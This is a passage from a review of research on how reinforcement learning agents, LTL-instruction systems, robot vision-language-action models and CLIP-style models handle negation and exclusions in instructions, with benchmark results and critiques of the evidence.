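An agent can pass an "or" test by always looking for the same one of the two objects, so León and colleagues used three kinds of map. Of the two named objects, one kind had only the first, along with a penalised object, another had only the second, and the third had both, along with two penalised objects. The results below are for networks trained on 20 objects in MiniGrid, again with the reliable score first.

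| Objects on the map | ResNet | Aligned network |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first-named | 6.14 / 1.49 | 2.61 / 0.39 |
| Only the second-named | 2.60 / 2.37 | 1.81 / 0.50 |
| Both | 5.03 / 1.75 | 3.13 / 0.37 |

The ResNet had learned to respond to the first object and ignore the second. It passed easily on maps with both objects, because finding the first was enough. Only the map without the first object showed that it ignored the second. The aligned network responded to both objects, though its reliable scores were lower.

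León and colleagues found that training must include all these cases. If both objects are always present, the agent can settle on whichever position in the instruction it learns first. If only one object is ever present, it doesn't learn to choose the nearer or safer of the two.

In the Minecraft-like grid, the ResNet failed the test with both objects even after training on 20 objects, scoring 2.16 and 2.23, although it had passed on "not". The aligned network passed all three tests in this grid with either training set. So "not" isn't always the harder operator, and an agent's result on one operator doesn't predict its result on the other. It is difficult to judge how stable these scores are because the printed standard deviations for the maps with both objects are almost all identical for 6 and 20 training objects, which looks like a copying error.

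### Three explanations for the failure of "not"

Hill and colleagues' agent did only slightly better than guessing after training on 40 negated words, while León and colleagues' ResNet followed new negations after training on 20. Failures like that of Hill and colleagues' agent might come from too few negated words, too much training on them, or a network poorly suited to its environment.

The rise from 0.40 to 0.78 in the 3D room shows that a larger and different set of words helped that agent. It can't show that about 100 words are necessary, because Hill and colleagues didn't vary the network or the training method. Having too few words may also have limited the single network that Cohen and colleagues trained for comparison with CERLLA, since its instructions applied "not" to only nine words.

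León and colleagues argue instead that Hill and colleagues trained for too long. A network often learns a general pattern first and then overfits, meaning it adjusts to details of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. To prevent this, León and colleagues set aside a third group of objects, the validation set. They tested the agent on these objects at intervals during training and kept the version that did best. Then they trained a ResNet on 20 objects until it stopped improving, without selecting a version this way.

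| Instruction | With validation set | Without validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 3.30 / 1.10 | 3.08 / 1.34 |
| Negated | 3.09 / 1.26 | 1.18 / 1.61 |

The extra training barely reduced performance on affirmative instructions, but the agent stopped responding correctly to "not". León and colleagues describe the overfitted agent as treating "copper ~" as one new name for every training object except copper. This is the same memorised list as before, but they also claim that it develops late in training and replaces a better way of handling "not".

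This comparison is the most direct evidence on the cause, because only the stopping point differs. It shows that longer training can make an agent lose its ability to follow "not". It is weaker evidence for León and colleagues' conclusion that the agent then did the opposite of what it was told, because the gap between 1.18 and 1.61 is smaller than the standard deviation of the second score (0.72) and there were only five training runs.

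Choosing a version of the agent by its results on other new objects also changes what the test measures. The agent doesn't learn from these validation objects, but the researchers use them to pick a point in training when it happens to generalise. The result shows that such a point exists, but someone who trained the agent until it was perfect on its training objects would miss it.

With six objects, the ResNet ignored its instructions even with a validation set, while the aligned network followed them. Both networks had the same objects and the same selection, so this supports the third explanation, the design of the network. Even an aligned network whose convolutional layers never learned anything did better than the ResNet. One plausible reason is that an aligned network keeps each square separate, so the later layers can compare the picture in the instruction with one object at a time,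 whereas a window that straddles two squares mixes their contents.

But alignment can't be a general requirement, because the unaligned ResNet did so well with 20 objects in MiniGrid. Alignment seems to lower the number of examples an agent needs. It depends on knowing the size of the squares in advance, and a 3D room seen through a moving camera has no squares.

The explanations are compatible. More words make lists harder to learn, early stopping ends training before a network can finish them, and a suitable design makes the rule easier to find. No experiment has varied all three together. León and colleagues didn't rerun the test in the 3D room with a validation set, so their explanation of the earlier result rests on an analogy between two quite different environments. Hill and colleagues found that agents generalised better in a 3D room than in a grid when putting objects in new places,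 which makes success in the grids more surprising. They didn't repeat that comparison with "not".

### Avoiding a new object on the way

All the instructions so far use the complement reading. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2021), in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, instead used instructions of the form "avoid c until you reach p", written −c U +p, where U stands for "until". The agent loses 1 point for stepping on c, gains 1 for reaching p, and loses 0.05 for any other step. They also trained the agents on affirmative conditions, such as moving only through soil or stone until reaching an axe, so whether an object is safe ground or a hazard depends on the plus or minus sign.

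They proposed a latent-goal network. Suppose two robots stand in the middle of rooms that are identical except that one has a red square in the corner and the other has a green square. "Go to the red square" in the first room and "go to the green square" in the second require the same movements, so representing them as the same goal would be efficient. One part of the network combines the instruction with the image and compresses the result into a few numbers, the latent goal. Another part describes the surroundings without access to the instruction. The layers that choose actions receive both.

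Compressing the goal into fewer numbers improved the scores of one version of the network. In the largest Minecraft-like maps, it scored 61.8 on new objects with 16 numbers for the goal and 41.2 with 256. (A score of 100 is the best result of any single run.) León and colleagues think that using more numbers lets the network store details of its training objects, which would fit the account of memorised lists. However, with 256 numbers the score on training objects also fell, from 86.1 to 71.7, so overfitting may not be the only reason.

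The control again varied what the agent was told. The task was always to avoid c and reach p, with objects the agent had never seen. The agent received the true instruction, only "reach p", or the reversed instruction to stay on c until it reached p. A random walker scored 12.5.

| Network | True instruction | "Avoid c" left out | "Avoid c" reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44.6 | 20.3 | 8.7 |
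| Plain, latent goal | 70.6 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| Attention | 55.8 | 16.9 | 10.8 |
| Attention, latent goal | 43.8 | 19.9 | 15.0 |
| PrediNet | 17.5 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| PrediNet, latent goal | 43.6 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

The plain network here has a single fully connected layer at its centre. The attention network weighs parts of its input against each other, and PrediNet is a related design meant to represent relations between objects.

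For the plain network with a latent goal, the score fell from 70.6 to 18.0 when the instruction no longer mentioned c, so the agent was using the exclusion rather than avoiding the object by chance. When only the sign changed, the score fell to 11.0. This is good evidence that a minus sign in front of an unfamiliar object changed the agent's route in the right way. As in the earlier study, the instruction contained a picture of the object, so the agent could match the picture to the map without knowing a word for the object.

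The standard PrediNet scored 17.5 when told to avoid c, close to its score without any mention of c. If it had overlooked the minus sign, it would have treated "avoid c" as "stay on c" and scored about 8. It responded to an affirmative condition about a new object, but a negated one had almost no effect. This failure differs from the 0.40 in the 3D room. Two relation networks, an older design that compares pairs of features, showed the same pattern as the standard PrediNet, scoring near 14 with or without the exclusion and below 8 when it was reversed.

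The failure did not show in total reward here either. In the largest Minecraft-like maps, the standard PrediNet scored 38.0 on new objects and the plain network scored 37.8, even though one ignored the exclusion on the control and the other followed it.

Latent goals helped two of the three designs in the table but hurt the attention network, whose score with the true instruction dropped from 55.8 to 43.8. León and colleagues report that the attention network with a latent goal scored 15.0 when the instruction was reversed, compared with 12.5 for a random walker. It therefore failed their full test, which requires a score below the random walker's, although they say both attention networks passed.

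They also claim to be the first to show that reinforcement learning agents can learn negation "in its classical interpretation", where "not p" means that p must be false. The control supports this claim for a "not" attached to a single object. In logic, "not" can apply to any formula, including one that contains "and" or "or", but the control didn't test this.

### "Not" in front of another operator

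A later experiment did test it, but with networks that solve logical formulas rather than act in an environment. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, gave each network a formula with up to five variables and asked for values that make it true. For "not a, and (b or c)", one correct answer is a false and b true. The training set had 800,000 formulas, so a shortage of examples was unlikely to be the problem.

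Langedijk and colleagues rewrote the training formulas so that a chosen pair of operators never appeared together, without changing the distribution of answers. For example, one set of networks was never trained on "not" applied directly to an "or". Its training formulas did apply "not" to variables and to other operators, and they used "or" in many other places. They also contained everything needed to express the missing combination another way, since "not (a or b)" is equivalent to "not a and not b".

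Every network was right at least 87% of the time on ordinary test formulas, though a random complete assignment would satisfy a formula in this collection half the time on average. In most cases the networks also handled pairs of operators they had never seen together, but "not" was the exception. A standard Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, failed on even the simplest formulas in which "not" applied to an operator it had never been paired with.

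Langedijk and colleagues then tried designs with more built-in structure. One gave the Transformer each symbol's position in the formula's tree of brackets, another processed the formula as a graph, and a third read it one symbol at a time. Results for "not" improved in two of three cases but stayed well below those for other unseen pairs. This supports the view that network design matters and counts against the idea that more examples are always enough. The networks lacked practice with "not" in front of each particular operator. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that the standard Transformer had to learn a separate "not" for every operator it could apply to.

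## Agents trained to follow temporal logic formulas

León and colleagues trained agents to "avoid c until you reach p", one of the simplest formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). Other systems accept much longer formulas, with several stages and something different to avoid at each stage. Their designers test them on formulas that were not used in training.

LTL formulas consist of propositions, such as "yellow", which is true whenever the agent is in a yellow region. They are joined by "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators for time. Three of these are enough here: F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". The formula "x U y" holds if y becomes true at some point and x is true at every step before then. What "not" rules out depends on where it stands:

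| Formula | In words | When the exclusion applies |
|---|---|---|
| ¬b U a | Not b until a | At every step before the agent reaches a |
| G ¬b | Always not b | At every step, forever |
| F (a ∧ ¬b) | Eventually a and not b | Only at the moment of success |
| F ¬b | Eventually not b | At one moment, so an agent that starts outside b succeeds at once |

Most exclusions in this section have the form ¬b U a, so "not" mostly means avoidance. The agent must reach a without entering b first, but it may enter b afterwards.

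A formula with two exclusions shows how the main systems differ:

$$\neg(\text{magenta} \lor \text{yellow})\ \mathsf{U}\ (\text{blue} \land \mathsf{F}\,\text{green})$$

One formula tested in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) requires a robot to avoid magenta and yellow until it reaches blue, and then to reach green. The robot drives across a walled floor with randomly placed coloured regions, and its sensors measure the distance to each colour.

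Yellow is forbidden only until the robot reaches blue, so something has to track whether it has reached blue yet. The three systems below use ordinary code for this.

### Rewriting the formula after every step

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, rewrite the formula as the agent moves, so that it contains only what remains to be done. The rule for "until" is

$$\text{prog}(\sigma,\ \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi) = \text{prog}(\sigma, \psi) \lor \big(\text{prog}(\sigma, \varphi) \land \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi\big)$$

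where σ is the set of propositions that are true now. Either the agent satisfies ψ from this step on, or it has respected φ at this step and the whole formula still applies. For the example, this gives:

| Where the robot is | What remains | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor, or green | The whole formula | 0 |
| Magenta or yellow | "False" | −1, and the episode ends |
| Blue | "Eventually green" | 0 |
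| Magenta or yellow, after blue | "Eventually green" | 0 |
| Green, after blue | "True" | 1, and the episode ends |

(At blue, the rule also keeps the option of starting again at a later blue region. Any run that does so also reaches green, so "eventually green" covers both cases.)

The network receives the remaining formula as a tree with "until" at the top. One branch leads to "not", then "or", which splits into "magenta" and "yellow". The other leads to "blue" and "eventually green". A graph neural network, which passes information between connected points of the tree, compresses the tree into a list of numbers. The policy chooses actions from these numbers and the robot's observations.

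The rewriting is exact, but the network still has to learn from rewards how to act when a "not" applies to an "or". The networks of Langedijk and colleagues failed on this kind of combination when they hadn't trained on it. Vaezipoor and colleagues pretrain the network on formulas without any environment, which makes later training faster.

### A list of regions to reach and avoid

DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate introduced in 2025, gives the network less to work out. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, describe its steps. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a diagram whose states record progress and whose arrows show which propositions lead from one state to the next. It then searches the diagram for paths to success. The example yields this plan:

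| Stage | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | Magenta, yellow |
| 2 | Green | Nothing |

The policy receives the whole plan. If a formula allows several plans, a second network estimates which one the agent is most likely to complete. The program has replaced the word "not" with an entry in the "avoid" column.

DeepLTL has to build the entire automaton and list all its successful paths before the agent can act, which limits it to fairly simple formulas. Abate and colleagues avoid this by labelling each state of the automaton with the formulas that remain to be satisfied there. Their method can then build the states one at a time, as the agent reaches them, and give the labels to the network.

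### One subgoal at a time

GenZ-LTL, the system in *One Subgoal at a Time*, extracts similar pairs of things to reach and avoid, but gives the policy only the current pair. Until the robot reaches blue, its policy has no information that green comes next.

Guo and colleagues also simplify what the robot observes. The robot starts with one set of distance readings per colour. A program replaces them with two sets, one for the region to reach and one for everything to avoid. If the robot must avoid both magenta and yellow, and magenta is 2 metres away in some direction and yellow is 5, the "avoid" reading in that direction is 2, the smaller distance. The network learns to approach whatever appears in the first set and keep away from whatever appears in the second, so it doesn't need colour names or have to combine the two exclusions itself.

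GenZ-LTL can also give up on a subgoal. For example, if the formula is ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) and the blue and green regions never overlap, the agent often still tries "blue and green" first because those regions are closer. GenZ-LTL switches to magenta after a time limit, while the systems that Guo and colleagues compared it with tended to get stuck.

An agent that handles subgoals separately can get stuck in dead ends. Vaezipoor and colleagues give the example of two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Each room has a blue square, but one also has a green square and the other a red one. If an agent told "blue, then green" plans only for blue, it picks the right room half the time. Skill machines have a milder form of this weakness because they also optimise one stage at a time.

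Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*. They used a floor where all green regions disappear once the robot enters purple, and the task was to visit purple and green in any order. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 51% of episodes, while DeepLTL, which receives the whole plan, succeeded in 90%.

### Success and violation rates

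Tests of these systems measure a success rate and a violation rate. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent satisfies the formula. The violation rate is the share in which it makes the formula impossible to satisfy, for instance by entering yellow too early. In the remaining episodes, the agent runs out of time. A low violation rate therefore means little on its own, since a robot can avoid violations by never moving.

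Some formulas, such as F (a ∧ (¬b U c)), can't be violated, because an agent that enters b after a can go back to a and start again. Five of the eight hardest formulas in the GenZ-LTL tests begin with "eventually" in this way, so the average violation rates across all eight understate how often agents break an exclusion when they can't start again.

Two other formulas from these tests make a better comparison. The short one is the running example. The long one begins with the same stage, but after blue the robot must avoid green until it reaches yellow, then reach green, then avoid blue until it reaches magenta. Each cell shows the success rate followed by the violation rate, in percent. The policy in the RAD-embeddings system receives a pretrained summary of the automaton.

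| System | Short formula | Long formula |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 39 / 38 | 8 / 49 |
| RAD-embeddings | 92 / 6 | 62 / 2 |
| DeepLTL | 88 / 9 | 78 / 12 |
| GenZ-LTL | 97 / 2 | 97 / 1 |

The extra stages made no difference to GenZ-LTL, which handles each stage only when it reaches it. LTL2Action did much worse on the long formula, although the robot's first task was the same in both. Its network receives the whole formula as a tree at the start, and the long formula's tree is much larger. RAD-embeddings violated the long formula less often than the short one, but only because it ran out of time in more than a third of the episodes.

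Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) tested the same systems more widely in *SpecRLBench*. "Familiar" formulas in the table come from the training distribution, and "new" ones lie outside it, for example by containing longer sequences of subgoals. The environments are a grid with letters, the floor with coloured regions, and a simulated robot arm that moves between coloured regions in space. GCRL-LTL, by Qiu, Mao and Zhu (2023), searches the automaton for a sequence of subgoals and pursues them with a policy trained on single propositions.

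| System | Letters, familiar | Letters, new | Floor, familiar | Floor, new | Arm, familiar | Arm, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59 / 13 | 1 / 23 | 58 / 21 | 4 / 40 | 37 / 13 | 0 / 53 |
| GCRL-LTL | 76 / 7 | 66 / 10 | 85 / 9 | 63 / 11 | 90 / 10 | 82 / 17 |
| RAD-embeddings | 91 / 8 | 79 / 11 | 92 / 6 | 69 / 15 | 96 / 1 | 75 / 2 |
| DeepLTL | 83 / 3 | 70 / 3 | 84 / 9 | 71 / 13 | 98 / 1 | 95 / 2 |
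| GenZ-LTL | 98 / 0 | 94 / 0 | 98 / 1 | 96 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

LTL2Action, which leaves the most interpretation to the network, almost never succeeded on new formulas. The arm broke an exclusion in more than half of its attempts. GenZ-LTL, which leaves the least interpretation to the network, lost at most 4 percentage points. However, the same research group built both GenZ-LTL and the benchmark, which has no situations like the locking doors.

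The benchmark also varied the length of the sequence and the number of excluded letters separately. As the sequences grew from 2 to 10 subgoals, LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL succeeded less often, even without exclusions. Excluding more letters at once made every system succeed less often. GenZ-LTL kept the lowest violation rate, while the rates of the other systems rose substantially. Some of this drop in success may come from the map rather than the formula. The version of the grid that Guo and colleagues used for GenZ-LTL has 49 squares, and each letter appears on two of them, so excluding four letters closes eight squares.

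Tasks that never end are harder still. The agent has to keep visiting some regions, or settle in one, while always staying out of others. DeepLTL violated such formulas in 17 to 37% of episodes on the grid and the floor, and GCRL-LTL in 23 to 56%. GenZ-LTL stayed at or below 5%. Small risks add up in long episodes. An agent with a 3% chance of a mistake on each leg of its route has a 37% chance of making at least one in 15 legs.

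### Why a threshold is a fragile way to avoid something

Guo and colleagues trace many of the violations to how GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL enforce exclusions. Both rely on a threshold, and the right setting can differ between formulas.

In a simplified version of such a rule, a network estimates how easily the robot could reach yellow as 0.9 to the power of the number of steps. The robot turns away when the estimate exceeds 0.7, which happens three steps from yellow. If it needs five steps to turn, it reacts too late. With a threshold of 0.5 it reacts six steps away, but then it can't pass between two yellow regions that are ten steps apart, because the estimate is 0.59 in the middle of the gap. If the network's estimates are 10% too low, the robot gets one step closer to yellow before it reacts.

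Training with a penalty has a different weakness, which is that the agent may risk a violation to reach the goal sooner. Suppose success gives 1, a violation gives −1, and the discount factor is 0.998. A direct route of 100 steps that ends in a violation 5% of the time is worth about 0.74. A safe detour of 250 steps is worth about 0.61, so the agent takes the direct route.

GenZ-LTL treats the exclusion as a constraint. A function h is positive inside an excluded region and zero or negative outside, and the agent learns a second value function from it:

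$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max_t h(s_t)$$

$V_h$ measures the worst moment on the route that policy π takes from s. Because it is a maximum, nothing later on the route can lower it. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. The agent looks for the most rewarding policy among those that keep $V_h$ at or below zero. If no policy can do this from its starting state, the agent minimizes the violation.

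In practice, the training algorithm approximates the constraint with a penalty whose weight it adjusts for each state. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will satisfy the constraint, and GenZ-LTL violated up to 7% of the endless tasks in its own paper.

### Giving the network Boolean formulas

In some environments several propositions can be true at once, as when a warehouse robot is in region A while carrying a crate and a vase. DeepLTL lists every acceptable combination separately, which hides what the combinations have in common. With four propositions a, b, c and d, for example, the list "a", "a and b", "a and d", "a, b and d" is equivalent to "a and not c".

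StructLTL, the system of Jackermeier and colleagues, uses a standard algorithm to find the shortest formula for each arrow in the automaton, then passes that formula to the network. The network builds a representation of the formula from a learned list of numbers for each proposition. For "not", it applies a learned transformation to the proposition's list, the same one for every proposition. For "and", it adds up the lists for the parts and transforms the sum. It then does the same for "or" with a different transformation. The network also takes later stages into account, so the agent can prepare for them.

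This design comes closer to an internal goal algebra than anything else in this section. "Crate" is represented the same way in "crate" and "not crate", and the designers built the operators to be reusable. The design doesn't guarantee that the policy acts correctly on the result of applying them.

To test this, Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents on conjunctions of at most two propositions and evaluated them on conjunctions of three. The table gives success rates in percent. GenZ-LTL ran without its simplified observations because they don't suit the warehouse.

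| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a crate and a vase in region A | 78 | 77 | 97 |
| The same, then put both down there | 4 | 59 | 96 |
| Have a crate and a vase at the door | 70 | 57 | 95 |
| The same, then put both down there | 12 | 45 | 77 |

The tasks that end with putting both objects down contain the condition "not vase and not crate and region A", or the same condition with the door in place of region A. The training formulas had at most one "not" per conjunction, so StructLTL had not been trained on this combination of negations. The "not" here is a complement because it describes the final state rather than the route. The results for DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL varied a lot between training runs, with margins of around 20 percentage points on many tasks.

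### Learning what the symbols refer to

All the systems so far have a program that detects when a symbol such as "yellow" is true. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) removes this program. Its agent sees only images and has to learn which part of the image is "lava" or "egg" while it learns to act.

The network learns to recognize symbols such as "lava" from the rewards. If the instruction is "not lava until egg" and the episode ends with a reward of −1, the last square the agent entered must have been lava. The training program runs each recorded episode through the automaton using the network's guesses about the symbols, compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, and adjusts the guesses to reduce the difference. Avoidance tasks were useful for this training because violations also provide information,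 whereas other tasks give a reward only when the agent completes the whole formula.

In a grid world, the agent did about as well as one that had the correct symbols. On tasks that required avoiding one thing throughout, it averaged a return of 0.990, compared with 0.992 for the agent with the correct symbols, where 1 means every episode succeeded. Both did worse on longer sequences, averaging 0.767 and 0.745 respectively.

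Avoidance results were very different on a continuous floor with coloured circles, where the agent identified symbols with over 95% accuracy and scored 0.999 on tasks without exclusions, but −0.008 on avoidance tasks. Giving it the correct symbols raised the avoidance score only to 0.002, so misread colours don't explain the failure. A lost "not" doesn't explain it either, because the code that rewrites the formula is exact. The policy had not learned to move in the required way. A return near zero could mean equal numbers of successes and violations, or that the agent mostly did nothing until time ran out.

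### What the code does and what the network does

Most of these systems use code for the logic and a neural network for the movement. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) extends this division to several agents. A central planner works out the subtasks, and each agent's policy carries out those assigned to it.

GenZ-LTL divides the work between agent and automaton most unevenly. On a floor with four colours that don't overlap, there are only 32 possible subgoals, because each of the four colours can be the one to reach, with eight possible sets of other colours to avoid. The agent can practise all of them. A new formula then only puts familiar subgoals in a new order, which the automaton supplies. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that the real difficulty lies in the many combinations of propositions, not in the structure of the formula.

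The best evidence of how much each part contributes comes from experiments that change only that part. Jackermeier and colleagues ran GenZ-LTL with and without its simplified observations. Without these, success on a version of the running formula with other colours fell from 93% to 84%. On the task of reaching red and staying there, the average time the agent spent in red fell from 412 steps out of 1,000 to 43. Some of GenZ-LTL's ability to generalise therefore comes from hand-written code that hides the colours, and how much depends heavily on the task.

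Another experiment kept StructLTL's automaton and formulas but replaced the part of the network that reads each formula. A network that read the formula as a plain string of symbols did worse, particularly as the formulas became more complex. A graph network applied to the formula's syntax tree learned quickly at first but didn't sustain its performance. Since the automaton and formulas were the same in every case, the difference must come from how the network represents "and", "or" and "not".

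None of these experiments leaves the negation of particular propositions out of training, as Hill and colleagues did when they trained an agent on "duck" but never on "not duck". GenZ-LTL's simplified observations would make such a test trivial, because the network would receive the same input for a newly excluded colour as for a familiar one. For StructLTL, the test would show whether the transformation for "not" works on a proposition that the agent has only ever had to reach.

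## Tests of pretrained robots, vision models and language models on exclusions

A robot that takes instructions in plain English usually has to learn the meaning of "except" from its training on text, images and demonstrations, because it has no separate program to work out what it should avoid.

Li and colleagues built NegaBench, a simulated test of how vision-language-action models (VLAs) handle exclusions. It has ten scenes, two for each of five kinds of exclusion. In every scene, a two-armed robot receives affirmative instructions, such as "pick up the drink that is green", and negated ones that need the same movements, such as "pick up the drink that is not red". The robot attempts each of the 25 affirmative and 13 negated instructions 100 times. A scripted controller has already succeeded in every arrangement of the objects, so every trial can be completed.

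Three pretrained models, GR00T, π0 and its successor π0.5, were further trained on 1,560 demonstrations of the affirmative instructions but none of negated ones. The table gives their success rates in percent, with affirmative instructions first.

| Kind of exclusion | Example | GR00T | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Any food except the chips | 60.1 / 1.3 | 30.8 / 14.8 | 91.6 / 3.5 |
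| Attribute | The drink that is not red | 63.8 / 0 | 58.5 / 44.0 | 88.0 / 0.5 |
| Comparison | A cup, but not the nearest | 70.0 / 4.0 | 75.5 / 18.0 | 89.0 / 7.0 |
| Destination | The tomato, but not into the box | 75.0 / 0 | 96.3 / 0 | 96.0 / 0 |
| Several at once | A bottle but not the water, on a plate but not the left one | 86.6 / 0 | 80.0 / 0.3 | 99.3 / 2.0 |
| Average | | 71.09 / 1.05 | 68.20 / 15.40 | 92.77 / 2.60 |

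π0.5 completed nearly all of the affirmative trials but only 35 of the 1,300 negated ones. A fourth model, APT, has a training procedure designed to preserve what its vision-language model already knows. It did little better on negated instructions, with 8.20% against 75.46% on affirmative ones.

### Ignoring the sentence or ignoring the "not"

A robot that ignored its instructions would do much better than this on the negated ones. If it moved as skilfully as π0.5 but chose at random among the results it had practised, it would average about 43%, after allowing for dropped objects and other movement errors. Most scenes have two of these results, for example taking the red drink or the green one, so it would choose correctly half the time. In the food scene, two of the three foods are acceptable. In the scenes with several exclusions, one of four combinations is correct.

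Li and colleagues report no such baseline, but their affirmative scores for each scene are enough to estimate one for each model.

| Model | Affirmative | Negated, if it chose blindly | Negated, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.09 | about 32 | 1.05 |
| π0 | 68.20 | about 30 | 15.40 |
| π0.5 | 92.77 | about 43 | 2.60 |

All three models did worse than blind choice on the exclusions but far better than blind choice on the affirmative instructions, where a robot that ignored the sentence could not exceed about 43% even with perfect movements. So the words do affect what these robots do. The robots seem to find the object, colour or place named in the sentence and act on it even when "not" comes before it, as Hill and colleagues' agent sometimes did.

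π0's higher score probably reflects a weaker response to adjectives, not a better grasp of "not". In the drink scene it succeeded on 65% of affirmative trials and 36% of negated ones. A robot that goes for the named colour 65% of the time, with or without a "not", would score 35% on the negated trials. In the scene with a full cup and an empty cup, π0 scored 52% on both kinds of instruction, about what a robot would get by choosing a cup at random.

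A robot given a negated instruction may fail by doing what was excluded, but it may also freeze or fumble because the sentence is unfamiliar, and a success rate doesn't separate these cases. Li and colleagues show pictures from ten negated trials with π0.5, five simulated and five real, in which the robot violates the exclusion. They don't count how often this happened compared with other failures.

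The scores also don't separate failures to understand "not" from failures to infer an unstated target. All three models failed every trial with "pick up the tomato but do not place it into the box", which names no destination except the box. A robot that understood the exclusion would still have to infer that the tomato belonged on the plate. "Put the tomato on the plate, not in the box" would remove this difficulty, but none of the 13 negated instructions names the acceptable result.

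On a physical arm, π0.5 completed 229 of 250 affirmative trials (91.6%) but only 31 of 250 negated ones (12.4%). Choosing at random between the permitted and excluded results would have given about 115 successes. The failure was clearest in a microwave task. The robot put the ceramic bowl in the microwave in 24 of 25 trials when asked for it, and the stainless-steel bowl in all 25. But it failed all 50 trials when told to put in a bowl "except the stainless-steel bowl". It also failed 49 of 50 trials in which it had to put everything except a diamond into a cabinet. The tableware task is weaker evidence because the robot succeeded in 17 of 50 trials, not far below the 24 or so expected from guessing.

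### Practising or rewriting the negated instructions

Li and colleagues also trained each model on 800 negated demonstrations alongside the affirmative ones.

| Model | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 75.46 | 68.85 |
| π0 | 71.68 | 71.25 |
| π0.5 | 91.41 | 88.60 |

So these networks can learn to respond correctly to sentences with "not". (NegaAlign, the researchers' own fix, doesn't use negated demonstrations.) But the robots trained on the same 13 negated instructions they were tested on, so they could have memorised that "not red" means "green". A test of "not" itself would have to leave some negated objects out of training, as Hill and colleagues did.

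Another approach is to remove the "not" before the robot receives the instruction. Li and colleagues gave each instruction and the camera image to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, which rewrote the instruction as an affirmative command for π0.5. In effect, this adds a formula processor outside the network. Success on negated instructions rose from 2.60% to 55.70%, but success on affirmative ones fell from 92.77% to 71.58% because Qwen3-VL-2B rewrote those too, sometimes wrongly.

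Some of the rewritten commands show where the translation went wrong:

| Original instruction | Command for the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The drink that is not red | Pick up the green drink | Correct |
| Any food except the chips, on the plate | Place any food on the plate | The exclusion is gone |
| A dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest one | The same sentence | Nothing has changed |
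| The tomato, but not into the box | Place the tomato on the table | Allowed, but the robot had practised the plate |

The rewriting worked best for attributes, with 94% success, and worst for comparisons, with 25.5%. "Not red" is easy to rewrite as an affirmative command when the other drink is green. For "not the nearest one", the translator has to judge distances from the picture. It produced a command to take the middle cup, but the robot had been trained to take the farthest.

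The result depends heavily on the translator. Qwen3-VL-2B has only about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is very small for a language model in 2026. A stronger translator might do much better, as GPT-4 did than GPT-3.5 in CERLLA, but the robot would still have to wait for it before each new sequence of movements.

### Captions that mention what is missing

Li and colleagues trace much of the robots' failure to their vision-language model, which connects words with what the camera sees. Much of the research on "not" in such models is about CLIP, an older model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP doesn't write text or control a robot, so these studies are only indirect evidence about robots.

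*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark with two kinds of test. In the retrieval test, the model must find images that fit both parts of a query, such as a beach without people, and is scored on its top five results. In the multiple-choice test, it must pick the correct description of an image from options that differ only in what they affirm or deny, such as "a dog but no cat" and "a cat but no dog". To create the exclusions, a language model suggests objects that are missing from an image. If the image has no labels to confirm that they are missing, an object detector checks.

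According to the summary in *Bi-MCQ* (2026), models scored close to chance and had a strong affirmation bias, meaning they tended to treat a caption that denies something as if it affirmed it. *HANCLIP* (2026), which proposes a fix and tests it on NegBench, also describes many modern models as close to chance.

Overlooking a negation can lead to a score near chance in one test and near zero in another. A model that overlooks the "no" in "a beach with no people" can barely distinguish it from "a beach with people", so it has to guess between them and scores near chance. A robot that overlooks the "not" in "the drink that is not red" picks the red drink and scores near zero.

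One likely cause is that the captions used for pretraining rarely contain negations. People usually describe what is in a picture, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of these captions contain a negation. *Bi-MCQ* argues that scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because problems persist even after training on captions with negations. It attributes the rest to the way these models compare images with text.

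Training on negated captions can also teach a model something narrower than "not". *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) distinguishes two cases. In one, the caption is wrong about something being absent, such as "no dog" for a photo of a dog, and the model has to reject it. In the other, the caption is right that something is absent, and the model has to find the matching image. Models trained on one case did worse on the other than the original CLIP. An operator that worked the same way everywhere would handle both cases. *Not Just What's There* therefore leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a separate component for negation.

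Researchers also disagree about the measurements. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that the conventional metrics are too flawed to show whether a CLIP model understands negation, and uses a larger multimodal model as a judge instead. It also finds that CLIP already encodes negation but makes little use of it. If so, a low score doesn't prove that a model fails to encode negation.

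Vision-language models that answer questions also have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 of them and found that performance falls and then rises as models get larger. GR00T, π0 and π0.5 have between 3.2 and 3.7 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to much larger robot models.

### Language models keep most simple bans

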